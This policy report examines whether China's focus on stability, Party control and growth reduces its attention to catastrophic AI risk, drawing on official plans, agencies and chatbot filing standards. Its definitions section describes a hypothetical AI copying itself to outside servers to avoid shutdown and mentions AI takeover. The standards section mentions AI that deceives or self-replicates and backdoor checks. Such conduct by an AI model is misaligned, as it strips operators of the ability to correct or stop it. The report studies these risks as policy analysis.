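# Do China's priorities of stability and growth reduce its attention to AI safety risk?

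## What is the claim, and who decides AI policy in China?

China and the United States are the two main developers of advanced artificial intelligence. China's party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, promotes AI as a source of economic growth and national strength. It also regulates AI closely to protect the Party's rule and social order. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) that China's core AI businesses were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 177 billion US dollars) in 2025, and that the country had over 6,200 AI companies.

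Since the late 2010s, some Chinese scientists have worried that very capable AI could do enormous damage. That worry had reached the policy debate by 2023, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Observers disagree about how much attention the party-state gives this risk, and about whether the priorities of growth and political control reduce that attention.

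Catastrophic AI risk, or "AI safety risk" for short, is the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, such as a cyberattack by AI systems that cuts off a whole country's electricity. Such harm could come from misuse, where a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. For example, a terrorist group might get a chatbot to help it make a dangerous pathogen. It could also come from loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. For example, a program might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down.

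Existential risks are catastrophic risks that threaten human survival or humanity's lasting control of its future. The usual example is AI takeover, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as advanced AI having aims at odds with ours and the power to overcome us. A long blackout would be catastrophic but not existential, so an official who plans for blackouts may not consider AI takeover.

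### The claim and its opposite

The claim is that the party-state attends less to catastrophic AI risk than it otherwise would because it puts stability, Party control and growth first. This is hard to test because nobody can observe a China with other priorities for comparison. Showing that Beijing worries little about runaway AI is not enough, since it might worry little for a reason that would still apply if its priorities were different. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) suggests one such reason. Chinese companies have limited computing power and progress more slowly, so they think AI is still a long way from improving itself very fast, and policymakers seem to share that outlook.

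There are three ways in which the priorities could reduce attention, and evidence for any one of them leaves the others open.

Other risks may use up regulators' time. If officials spend their days checking what chatbots reply about Taiwan, they have fewer hours left to check for help with pathogens. Companies feel the same pull. SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that a Chinese developer usually fears a breach of the rules on politically sensitive content more than any future capability of its model, because the breach could cost it its business. (SCSP is the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group.)

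Growth targets may reward fast adoption of AI. In its August 2025 AI+ initiative to spread AI through the economy and government, the State Council (China's cabinet) set a goal of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Local officials also have their own reasons to show high adoption, because they get credit for systems in use and probably little for preventing a disaster.

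The Party also limits public debate. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the lack of public resistance to "control, not consent". When fewer people can complain about AI in public, officials face less pressure to address its dangers. It is less clear how far this applies to catastrophic risk, because the Chinese scientists who warn about it most loudly also advise the government and can make their case in private.

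The opposite claim, that these priorities increase China's attention to AI safety risk, starts from the same facts. A state intent on control has a motive to restrain dangerous AI, because a system that escapes its operators' control also escapes the Party's. It also has the power to do so. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how, in the regulatory crackdown of 2020 to 2022, the government wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars and fined the technology company Alibaba $2.8 billion. Stopping a model launch would be a small step by comparison. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, has rejected the idea that safety and development conflict. In a Davos speech reported by the newsletter AI Safety in China, he said that a driver needs working brakes before he can press the accelerator. CNA's *How China is preparing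 for the risk of AI escaping human control* likewise describes Beijing as treating an escape from human oversight as serious enough to plan for, though it sees the risk as one that standards and state supervision can contain.

The state's means of control could also make officials complacent. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. Officials who expect those measures to work have less reason to prepare for their failure.

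### Why "AI safety" in a Chinese document can mislead

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers mostly use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate attacks, so translators have to decide which to use. The official English title of the Chinese standard *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* uses "security", but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" in most of its translation. CSET explained in a note that the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the translator used both words, separated by a slash.

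The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and it can also refer to protecting the Party, which neither English word conveys. It is used in "political security", the official term for the security of Party rule, the political system and its ideology. *Security*, a Decoding China glossary entry on official usage, defines state security as consolidating the Party's ruling position and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. One standard for generative AI lists more than 30 *anquan* risks. CSET points out that some of these are familiar everywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, while others concern how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and history.

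The ambiguity has already led to a dispute over a pledge on *anquan* that China's main AI companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as a sign of a surprising consensus with foreign developers about preventing catastrophe. Alex Colville disagreed in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He noted that ten of the 17 signatories had also contributed to official standards that put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks, and concluded that the pledge probably meant *anquan* in that sense. The overlap is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than Colville suggests, because a company can help write a censorship standard and also test its models for weapons risks.

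Readers can also err in the other direction. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for an AI *anquan* "supervision and regulation system". Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, told the China Media Project that this was the first time such a high-level document had referred to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than content. Yet Singer and colleagues report that the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official writing about the same goal in the *People's Daily* asked for research on keeping large models controllable. The dangers listed after *anquan* are therefore a better guide to its meaning than the word alone.

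### Who decides

About ten bodies matter in Chinese AI policy. Sheehan mapped most of them in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, but he warned that outsiders find their turf wars very hard to follow and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

| Body | What it does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Party centre (top leaders and Party commissions) | Sets direction and approves major policy | Party rule, growth and national strength |
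| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Online content and political security |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes AI standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework under CAC supervision | A wide range of risks, from content to loss of control |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Runs civilian intelligence; helps to test for cyber weaknesses | Political security and foreign threats |
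| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy and leads the AI+ initiative | Growth and adoption |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Promotes AI in industry; co-signs CAC rules | Industrial use and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises leaders on science; funds major projects | Long-term strategy and foreign "chokepoints" |
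| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | State think tank under MIIT; tests models | Technical support for policy and industry |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Does research, tests models and has written a frontier-risk framework | Capability and safety together |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links existing institutions; speaks for China abroad | International exchange on frontier AI |

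The Party holds the real power. The ministries and the CAC write nearly all the regulations, while the leaders above them set the direction and give approval. The CAC has close access to the top leaders because it doubles as the office of a Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff. The NDRC gained influence after the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. China's leaders saw how far behind they were and, as Sheehan understands it, asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. They never announced this, and he does not know how well it works.

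The lead agency has changed with the leadership's priorities. In Singer and Sheehan's history, MOST led from 2017 to early 2020, when Beijing wanted rapid development. The CAC dominated the crackdown that followed, but from late 2022 it had to share influence with the NDRC as the economy weakened. The title of an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan reflects the thinking of that last period: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The title uses the word *anquan* for security and treats growth itself as a security measure.

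SCSP sorts the main bodies into two camps. It puts the MSS and the CAC, which worry about information and social order, on the side of "control", and the NDRC and MIIT, which want AI in use quickly, on the side of "speed". This works as a first sketch of who argues for what, though SCSP itself calls it imperfect. MIIT co-issued the rules on labelling AI-generated content, the CAC supervises the committee behind the safety framework, and all of these bodies answer to the same Party centre.

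There are more exceptions. The NDRC was the second signatory of the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC. According to ChinAI, people from both MIIT and the police ministry helped write CAICT's 2025 report on *anquan*. The "control" bodies also don't ask for a slower pace. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on AI dangers in September 2026 in a magazine that the CAC manages. He put "hostile forces" and their "public-opinion wars" at the top, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. In SCSP's reading, his remedies were stronger Party leadership, tighter information control and more domestic technology.

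A larger problem with the division into two camps is that catastrophic risk falls outside both. The people who work on it are at TC260 under the CAC, CAICT under MIIT, the Shanghai laboratory and universities. SCSP judges that they have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was the closest thing they had to an institutional home. Britain and the United States had announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and a year later the United States was about to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. Foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it could not be considered for an invitation without an institute. By Sheehan's account, Chinese experts who cared about AI safety pressed for one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The result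 was an association of existing institutions, which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. The people behind it include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that it mainly represented China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, showed few signs of testing models itself. They thought the government backed it largely to gain a seat in international talks. It is not formally part of the government, though Sheehan and others have heard that it comes under the NDRC, which SCSP classes as a "speed" body.

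### What would count as attention

Attention is hard to see from outside, and some signs of it cost much less than others. From weak to strong:

1. Words in speeches and official articles. In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly of "loss of control" (失控), his first known use of the term for AI in particular, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of China specialists. Even there a contributor found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about AI systems with the wrong aims. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a warning that AI could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some may take this for the journal's own view, and that the article contains no call to slow down.

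2. Guidance. TC260's framework of 2025 includes the possibility that AI will one day compete with humanity for control, in a passage that Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes. The framework binds no company. It does show where experts spend their drafting time, and TC260 now uses its list of risks to plan new technical standards, some of which may later harden into duties. Rank matters too: a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control in a report but made it a medium-to-low priority, AI Safety in China found, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

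3. Binding duties. Developers must register AI models with the authorities before release, but no law makes them test whether a model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. A duty also has to be enforceable. Regulators once required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan describe as too vague to enforce.

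4. Money and staff. A ministry that pays people to look for dangerous capabilities has given up something else it could have bought. CnAISDA scores poorly here, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists limited resources among its features.

5. Releases delayed or changed. This is the strongest sign, since the developer or the state gives up speed, which the growth targets reward. On June 29, 2026 a State Council meeting under Premier Li Qiang called for better systems of testing and certification, and Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) took this to mean that Beijing was getting ready to gate model releases. Until some model actually waits, the meeting's call is still only words. The reason for a delay matters as well: a launch that regulators hold up over answers about Tiananmen Square is evidence of censorship and has no bearing on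 pathogens.

Secrecy limits the evidence on how much attention AI safety gets in China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results, so a lack of public evidence may reflect unpublished safety work as well as neglect.

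## What is the Chinese state trying to speed up, and why?

The Chinese government publishes much more about how it wants to spread AI than about how it tests AI for danger, so the growth half of the claim is easier to check. Two documents contain most of the policy. The State Council (2025) issued the AI+ initiative in August 2025, with goals through 2035. In March 2026 the national legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. Ministries take their priorities and budgets from these plans, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the 15th is the first plan since today's type of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

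### Why Beijing wants AI in the economy

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, opens by describing sluggish demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, an ageing population, and risks in real estate, local government debt and small banks. It calls the task of finding new sources of growth "formidable". The economy grew by 5% in 2025, to 140.19 trillion yuan, according to the annual government work report, *政府工作报告* (Li, 2026). Planners set no single growth figure for the years to 2030, but they want output per person in 2035 to be double that of 2020. AI is supposed to supply part of the increase by raising output per worker.

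*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that planners now treat AI as something to put to productive use, whereas in the previous plan, from 2021, they treated it mainly as a field of frontier science. The draft of the new plan mentions AI 52 times, up from 11 in the previous one, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*.

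The other motive is national strength. The drafters write of securing the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Chips are central to that, and integrated circuits come first in their list of technologies that need "decisive breakthroughs". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that the state is to take "extraordinary measures" to depend less on foreign technology. The measures target high-performance AI chips, the software that runs on them, better factories for advanced chips, and the equipment and materials those factories need.

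The State Council also wants AI for the state's own work, such as public security warnings, disaster response and the "precise identification of information" online. Growth and stability therefore do not always compete, because some of the AI development the state is speeding up directly serves political control.

### What the adoption targets count

The AI+ targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 apply to the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The State Council does not define that rate. It could mean the share of people who own such a device, the share of firms that use one, or the share of new products with AI inside. Elsewhere in the document, the State Council lists the smart devices as connected cars, phones and computers with AI, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Replacing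 an old phone with one that has AI might therefore count towards the target, even if the owner never uses a chatbot.

Even well-informed readers disagree about what the 70% figure means. In the official *Science and Technology Daily* article *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, Lin (2025) took it to mean the adoption of AI applications in six priority areas: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The South China Morning Post described the 2030 target as bringing AI into 90% of the economy. The official text does not support that reading, since a country could have AI phones in most homes while most of its factories worked as before.

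Local governments can easily copy the 90% target even though it is undefined. Chongqing, a large municipality in the southwest, adopted it in July 2026 in its AI plan, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan also sets a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries by 2030, and the same sentence calls for safety governance and regulation to be "basically" sound by then. Superiors can see how far an official falls short of 250 billion yuan, but nobody can say how far a safety system falls short of "basically" sound.

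The targets for the industry's size have a similar problem, since official figures for 2025 differ by a factor of about four. The industry minister put core AI businesses at 1.2 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). A research institute under his ministry counted 4.77 trillion yuan for the "core industries for smart economy" and forecast 12.6 trillion by 2030, according to Ma's *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (2026).

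Commentators usually cite a national goal of more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.45 trillion) by 2030 for "AI-related industries". Zheng Shanjie, head of the NDRC, gave this figure at a press conference, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). Growth rates calculated from this goal are unreliable because it probably covers different categories from the minister's 1.2 trillion and the institute's 4.77 trillion. It would mean growth of more than eightfold in five years from the minister's figure, or roughly a doubling from the institute's.

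City figures add to the doubt about the minister's national total. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, which would be nearly half of that total. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) reports that the city wants to pass the same mark in 2026. The cities may count more generously than the minister.

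### Funds, computing power and local officials

The State Council told ministries and provinces to increase fiscal support for AI, use government purchasing, and build up "patient capital", meaning money from investors who will wait years for a return. It also asked for systems that tolerate trial and error in AI applications, presumably to protect people who back projects that fail. It told officials to use propaganda to build a "broad and cohesive social consensus" behind the initiative.

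The state's goals are easier to find than the amounts it plans to spend on them. The Plan's chapter on company innovation names a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund and national acquisition funds but doesn't give their size. It also promises companies a larger tax deduction for research. Planners expect total research and development spending, public and private, to grow by more than 7% a year from a base of 2.8% of GDP, or about 3.9 trillion yuan at 2025 GDP. Only part of that goes to AI.

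Computing power is a more direct subsidy. Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which small firms cannot afford. In EUCLERA's translation, planners want to lower those firms' costs, to have governments buy computing services, and to link data centres into a national network that can match spare capacity with demand. Cities are already building. Beijing added 38,000 petaflops of AI computing power in 2025, which brought its total to 60,000 and nearly tripled its capacity in a year. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.)

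The state has a separate policy for manufacturing. The *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, sets goals of selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for others to follow, creating two or three companies with global influence, and having three to five general-purpose large models in deep use across manufacturing.

Local governments do much of the daily work of promoting AI. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe what they saw around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Local governments offer AI firms office space, faster logistics, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, which is often the most valuable. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part, reports that superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation output,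 and social stability.

Graylin cites no personnel rules for this list, but it fits what the cities advertise. Shanghai's officials, for example, credit specific city policies for the growth of their AI industry. If Graylin is right, a mayor gains on at least two of the four measures by attracting an AI laboratory, but on none by asking it to test for dangerous capabilities. The social stability measure could cover an AI disaster, but the disaster would affect a mayor's record only after it had happened.

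Central and local governments also want shares in AI start-ups, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. Firms that hope to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a company partly owned by the Chinese state. Ownership could give officials another way to make a laboratory more careful, though Graylin and colleagues give no indication that officials want shares for that reason.

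### What the Plan's safety clauses cover

The Plan has a section on regulating AI. Planners want better laws and ethical guidelines, stronger registration of algorithms, security assessments before use, and a risk management system that covers an AI product's whole life, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* traces this language to remarks that Xi made to the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, in April 2025. It describes the amount of detail as surprising for a document that is mainly about economic and social development.

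Planners name a much narrower set of dangers. They promise to crack down on data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, but the section doesn't mention pathogens, cyberattacks by AI systems, loss of control or any other AI risk. The State Council's AI+ initiative has its own clause on security, which lists hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and algorithmic bias among the risks.

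*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* argues, reasonably, that the focus on general institutions suits a document that has to last five years, since a list of specific risks might soon be out of date. An emergency response system built for deepfakes could also help in a worse emergency. The Plan's research agenda includes interpretability, which aims to explain how a model reaches its outputs and could help detect dangerous behaviour. The NDRC also promised in its 2026 work report to speed up a framework for preventing AI safety risks.

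But planners chose to name harms that already produce complaints. Their indicators reflect similar priorities. The Plan lists 20 national indicators, eight of them binding, meaning that governments have to meet them. The two under "Security and Safeguards", grain capacity and energy capacity, are both binding. None of the 20 measures AI safety. None measures AI adoption either, so the AI+ percentages carry less weight than the grain target. The closest indicator to AI adoption is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%.

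The drafters rank political security first among national security concerns. The chapter with this ranking covers the whole country and is not specific to AI. It still makes clear which kind of *anquan* (a word that means both "safety" and "security") a ministry should put first when two kinds need the same staff.

### Is China trying to build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Observers disagree about whether China is racing to build it or mainly wants to spread the use of the AI it already has. The answer affects how much risk China's growth policy creates, because the worst loss-of-control scenarios generally involve systems at least as capable as AGI.

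The main official evidence of an AGI goal is the Plan's phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The Plan also calls for feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which developers need to train frontier models, and a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

DeepSeek offers some further evidence. Graylin reports that the company has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite it. It is moving towards models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, because it considers this necessary for AGI. If the state does underwrite DeepSeek, it is funding an AGI project, whether or not any state plan mentions AGI.

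But the phrase in the Plan is weaker than it looks in English. The Chinese term (通用人工智能) can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* warns that it need not have the associations of "AGI". The word "exploring" also sets no date or method. Trivium China thinks it suggests that Beijing is not yet convinced that current methods of scaling up models are the only route. In the same passage, planners ask for industry-specific models alongside general ones and want valuable applications to drive improvements. The state has set deadlines and named a lead ministry for AI adoption, but not for AGI.

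Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced models, after meetings with large companies about restricting foreign access to the most capable ones. But leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models. Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues' collection, argues that Beijing's commitment to sharing AI openly amounts to a rejection of the arms-race view, in which a small lead at the frontier decides everything. Restricting the best models would suggest that Beijing values such a lead more than Loke's argument implies.

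The companies' idea of AGI makes the dispute smaller than it sounds. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and see it as one long-term goal among several. A government that wants AI agents in most workplaces would welcome such a system, which would also bring many of the dangers people associate with AGI. A policy of adoption therefore doesn't keep China away from dangerous capabilities, though it probably makes the state less willing to fund capabilities that have no obvious use.

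The goals of adoption and AGI differ most over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems in a loop that could speed up progress. A government racing to AGI would want that loop as early as possible. The State Council puts science first among the six fields of the AI+ initiative and wants AI to speed up research in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks, but it does not name AI research itself. This fits Chan's report that Chinese companies think fast self-improvement is still a long way off. On balance, the evidence suggests that the state's main aim is adoption, and that AGI is an ambition of some companies that the state is willing to support.

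### How far Chinese developers trail

The gap is widest in chips. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that these were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. One rated them below the H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. Engineers also lose time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Developers of frontier models therefore still rely largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they access through partners outside China.

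Huawei is compensating for its weaker chips by linking many of them together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 chips so that they work more like a single computer. Graylin expects this to help with training but to do much less to lower the cost of running models for users. That would complicate China's push for adoption, because using AI agents everywhere requires running models cheaply all day.

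The gap between the models themselves looks smaller. Loke mentions an American lead of "a few months", but only in passing and without a test to support it. She says Chinese developers are keeping up and at times leading. If she is roughly right, the gap is a poor reason for officials to wait. A dangerous capability in an American model could appear in a Chinese one within the same year, and new rules often take longer than that to write.

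### Jobs, where growth and stability conflict

Planners expect output per worker to grow faster than GDP, which can happen only if the number of people in work falls. In 2025 output per worker rose by 6.1% and GDP by 5%, so about 1% fewer people were working. In an ageing country, this need not mean more unemployment, because people are retiring. But if AI replaced workers faster than they retired, urban unemployment could soon exceed the Plan's 5.5% ceiling, since Li puts the 2025 average at 5.2%.

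Officials have prepared for job losses in more detail than for any other harm from AI. The Plan includes training subsidies, support for industries that employ many people, an early-warning system to prevent mass unemployment, and checks on how major policies and projects affect employment. The State Council wants AI agents to go first into jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and wants to steer innovation money towards fields that create work. The government is also drafting a separate policy on AI and employment, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

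Workers have already resisted AI adoption. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the American think tank New America, writes that courts across China have ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. Such rulings make it more expensive to replace staff, and so make the adoption targets harder to meet. In Wuhan, taxi drivers protested after the technology company Baidu put a fleet of driverless taxis on the streets, and the protests caught the leadership's attention. Sacks does not say what the leadership then did, so the case is stronger evidence that leaders were concerned than that they slowed adoption.

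Her general explanation is that Chinese regulators often write rules in response to incidents because the Party must show that it answers public demands in order to keep its authority. This supports part of the opposite claim, since concern for stability here draws the state's attention to harm from AI. But the pressure comes from people who have already lost something and can protest or sue. No such group exists for catastrophic AI risk, and one would probably form only after a disaster.

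## What do China's binding AI rules require?

China has no single law on AI. The CAC and other ministries write a separate rule for each kind of AI service, often after people have started using it. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) notes that many observers call this approach "vertical", in contrast to the European Union's "horizontal" approach, which covers many uses of AI in one law. Officials write each rule to address particular harms, so the rules are a fair record of the dangers they have been willing to make companies act on.

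### Seven rules and the harms they address

| Rule | In force | Main duties | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised feeds; avoid addictive design and unfair pricing; register influential algorithms | Manipulation of opinion; exploitation of users and gig workers |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes; get consent before altering a person's face or voice | Deepfakes, fraud and false news |
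| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Keep outputs lawful and politically acceptable; protect personal data; assess and file public services | Banned content, discrimination and loss of privacy |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks in the file data | Deception and untraceable content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state must support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring; higher fines for companies | Network attacks, data leaks and AI risk in general terms |
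| Human-like interaction services | July 2026 | Protect children; intervene when a user is in danger | Emotional dependence and self-harm |
| Cybercrime law | Draft (2026) | Prevent and punish crime committed through networks | Online fraud and the supply of tools to criminals |

The 2022 rules cover the software that selects what people see in a news feed or an online shop. They also protect delivery riders, whose apps had set deadlines that pushed them to ride dangerously. The CAC set up a registry of algorithms under these rules, and the later rules on synthetic media and generative AI also use it.

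The 2023 rules on generative AI are the most important for chatbots. Among other things, they require a model offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values" and to appear in a public registry before launch, according to War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy.

The Cybersecurity Law is the only one of the seven passed by the national legislature, so it ranks above the ministries' rules. An article on AI in its amended text commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article covers both growth and safety, but it doesn't require developers to run any specific test.

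No rule in force specifically addresses AI help with pathogens or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. The Cybersecurity Law comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk because it bans attacks on networks, whatever tools the attacker uses. The draft cybercrime law would add to that ban. But punishing attackers doesn't show, before a model is released, what it would let them do.

### How a company files a chatbot

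Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it must file the service with the CAC and include test results. The tests come from a standard that has had two versions.

According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called TC260-003, gave companies a clear benchmark for the security assessment in Article 17 of the generative AI rules. In November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it. The "T" marks the new standard as recommended rather than compulsory. But it is meant to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to file.

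The main steps are:

1. Clean the training data. The company samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters all the data it has kept. Staff check at least 4,000 items by hand, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

2. Build a list of at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content, and update it every week.

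3. Write at least 2,000 test questions, and update them every month. The company puts at least 1,000 of them to the chatbot and has people judge the answers. It also runs a sample of the same size that software judges. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks on the standard's list.

4. Test refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, it must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second.

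5. Report the results. The 2024 version lets the company do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the work itself, the legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report.

6. File, launch and keep watching. After launch, the company needs staff to monitor the service, and it must repeat its safety assessment after important updates.

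The questions that the chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about politics. The company has to train the chatbot to give acceptable answers, which probably takes more staff time than blocking keywords.

The 2025 standard is looser in places. The 2024 version required providers to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers may now set those limits themselves, but they face a new requirement to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

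### Counting the 31 risks

Both versions list the same 31 risks under five headings, and both set a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Heading | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
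| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The list has eight risks under the heading "core socialist values", five commercial risks, 16 involving discrimination or violations of personal rights, and two about reliability. None of the listed risks is specifically catastrophic. How many of the first eight count as political depends on how broadly one reads the heading. Three of the eight directly concern the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The others include pornography, terrorist propaganda and false information, which many governments also restrict.

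The standard is therefore more than a censorship test, though it gives political risks extra weight. They make up about a quarter of the listed risks but over a third of the minimum number of test questions. Each political risk also needs at least 200 keywords, compared with 100 for each type of discrimination and no set number for the other risks.

A company could fit some catastrophic risks into the existing list. Instructions for making a pathogen might count as "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", or as content that another law prohibits. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses what the other 870 of the required 2,000 cover. It could use all of those to test for weapons risks, but it could also pass without including any such questions.

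The 90% pass mark would be a poor safeguard against weapons anyway. A chatbot that gave 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions would pass. That may be tolerable if the bad answers are rude or inaccurate, but not if even one is a working recipe for a nerve agent. A serious weapons test would also need experts to judge whether an answer would really help an attacker, which a keyword list can't do.

### The sentence on self-replication and weapons

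The 2024 version did mention catastrophic risks, in one sentence of its general provisions. TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk that people would use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

But the sentence is in chapter 4, and the required assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. A company therefore had to report on its keyword list and complaints channel, but not on whether its model could copy itself.

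The 2025 version drops the sentence and mentions neither self-replication nor weapons. This doesn't necessarily mean officials had stopped worrying, since the drafters built the new version around checks with a clear pass or fail, and "exercise caution" is hard to check. TC260 also covers catastrophic risks in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Still, the drafters could have made the warning into a test, instead of dropping it, when they turned a technical document into a national standard.

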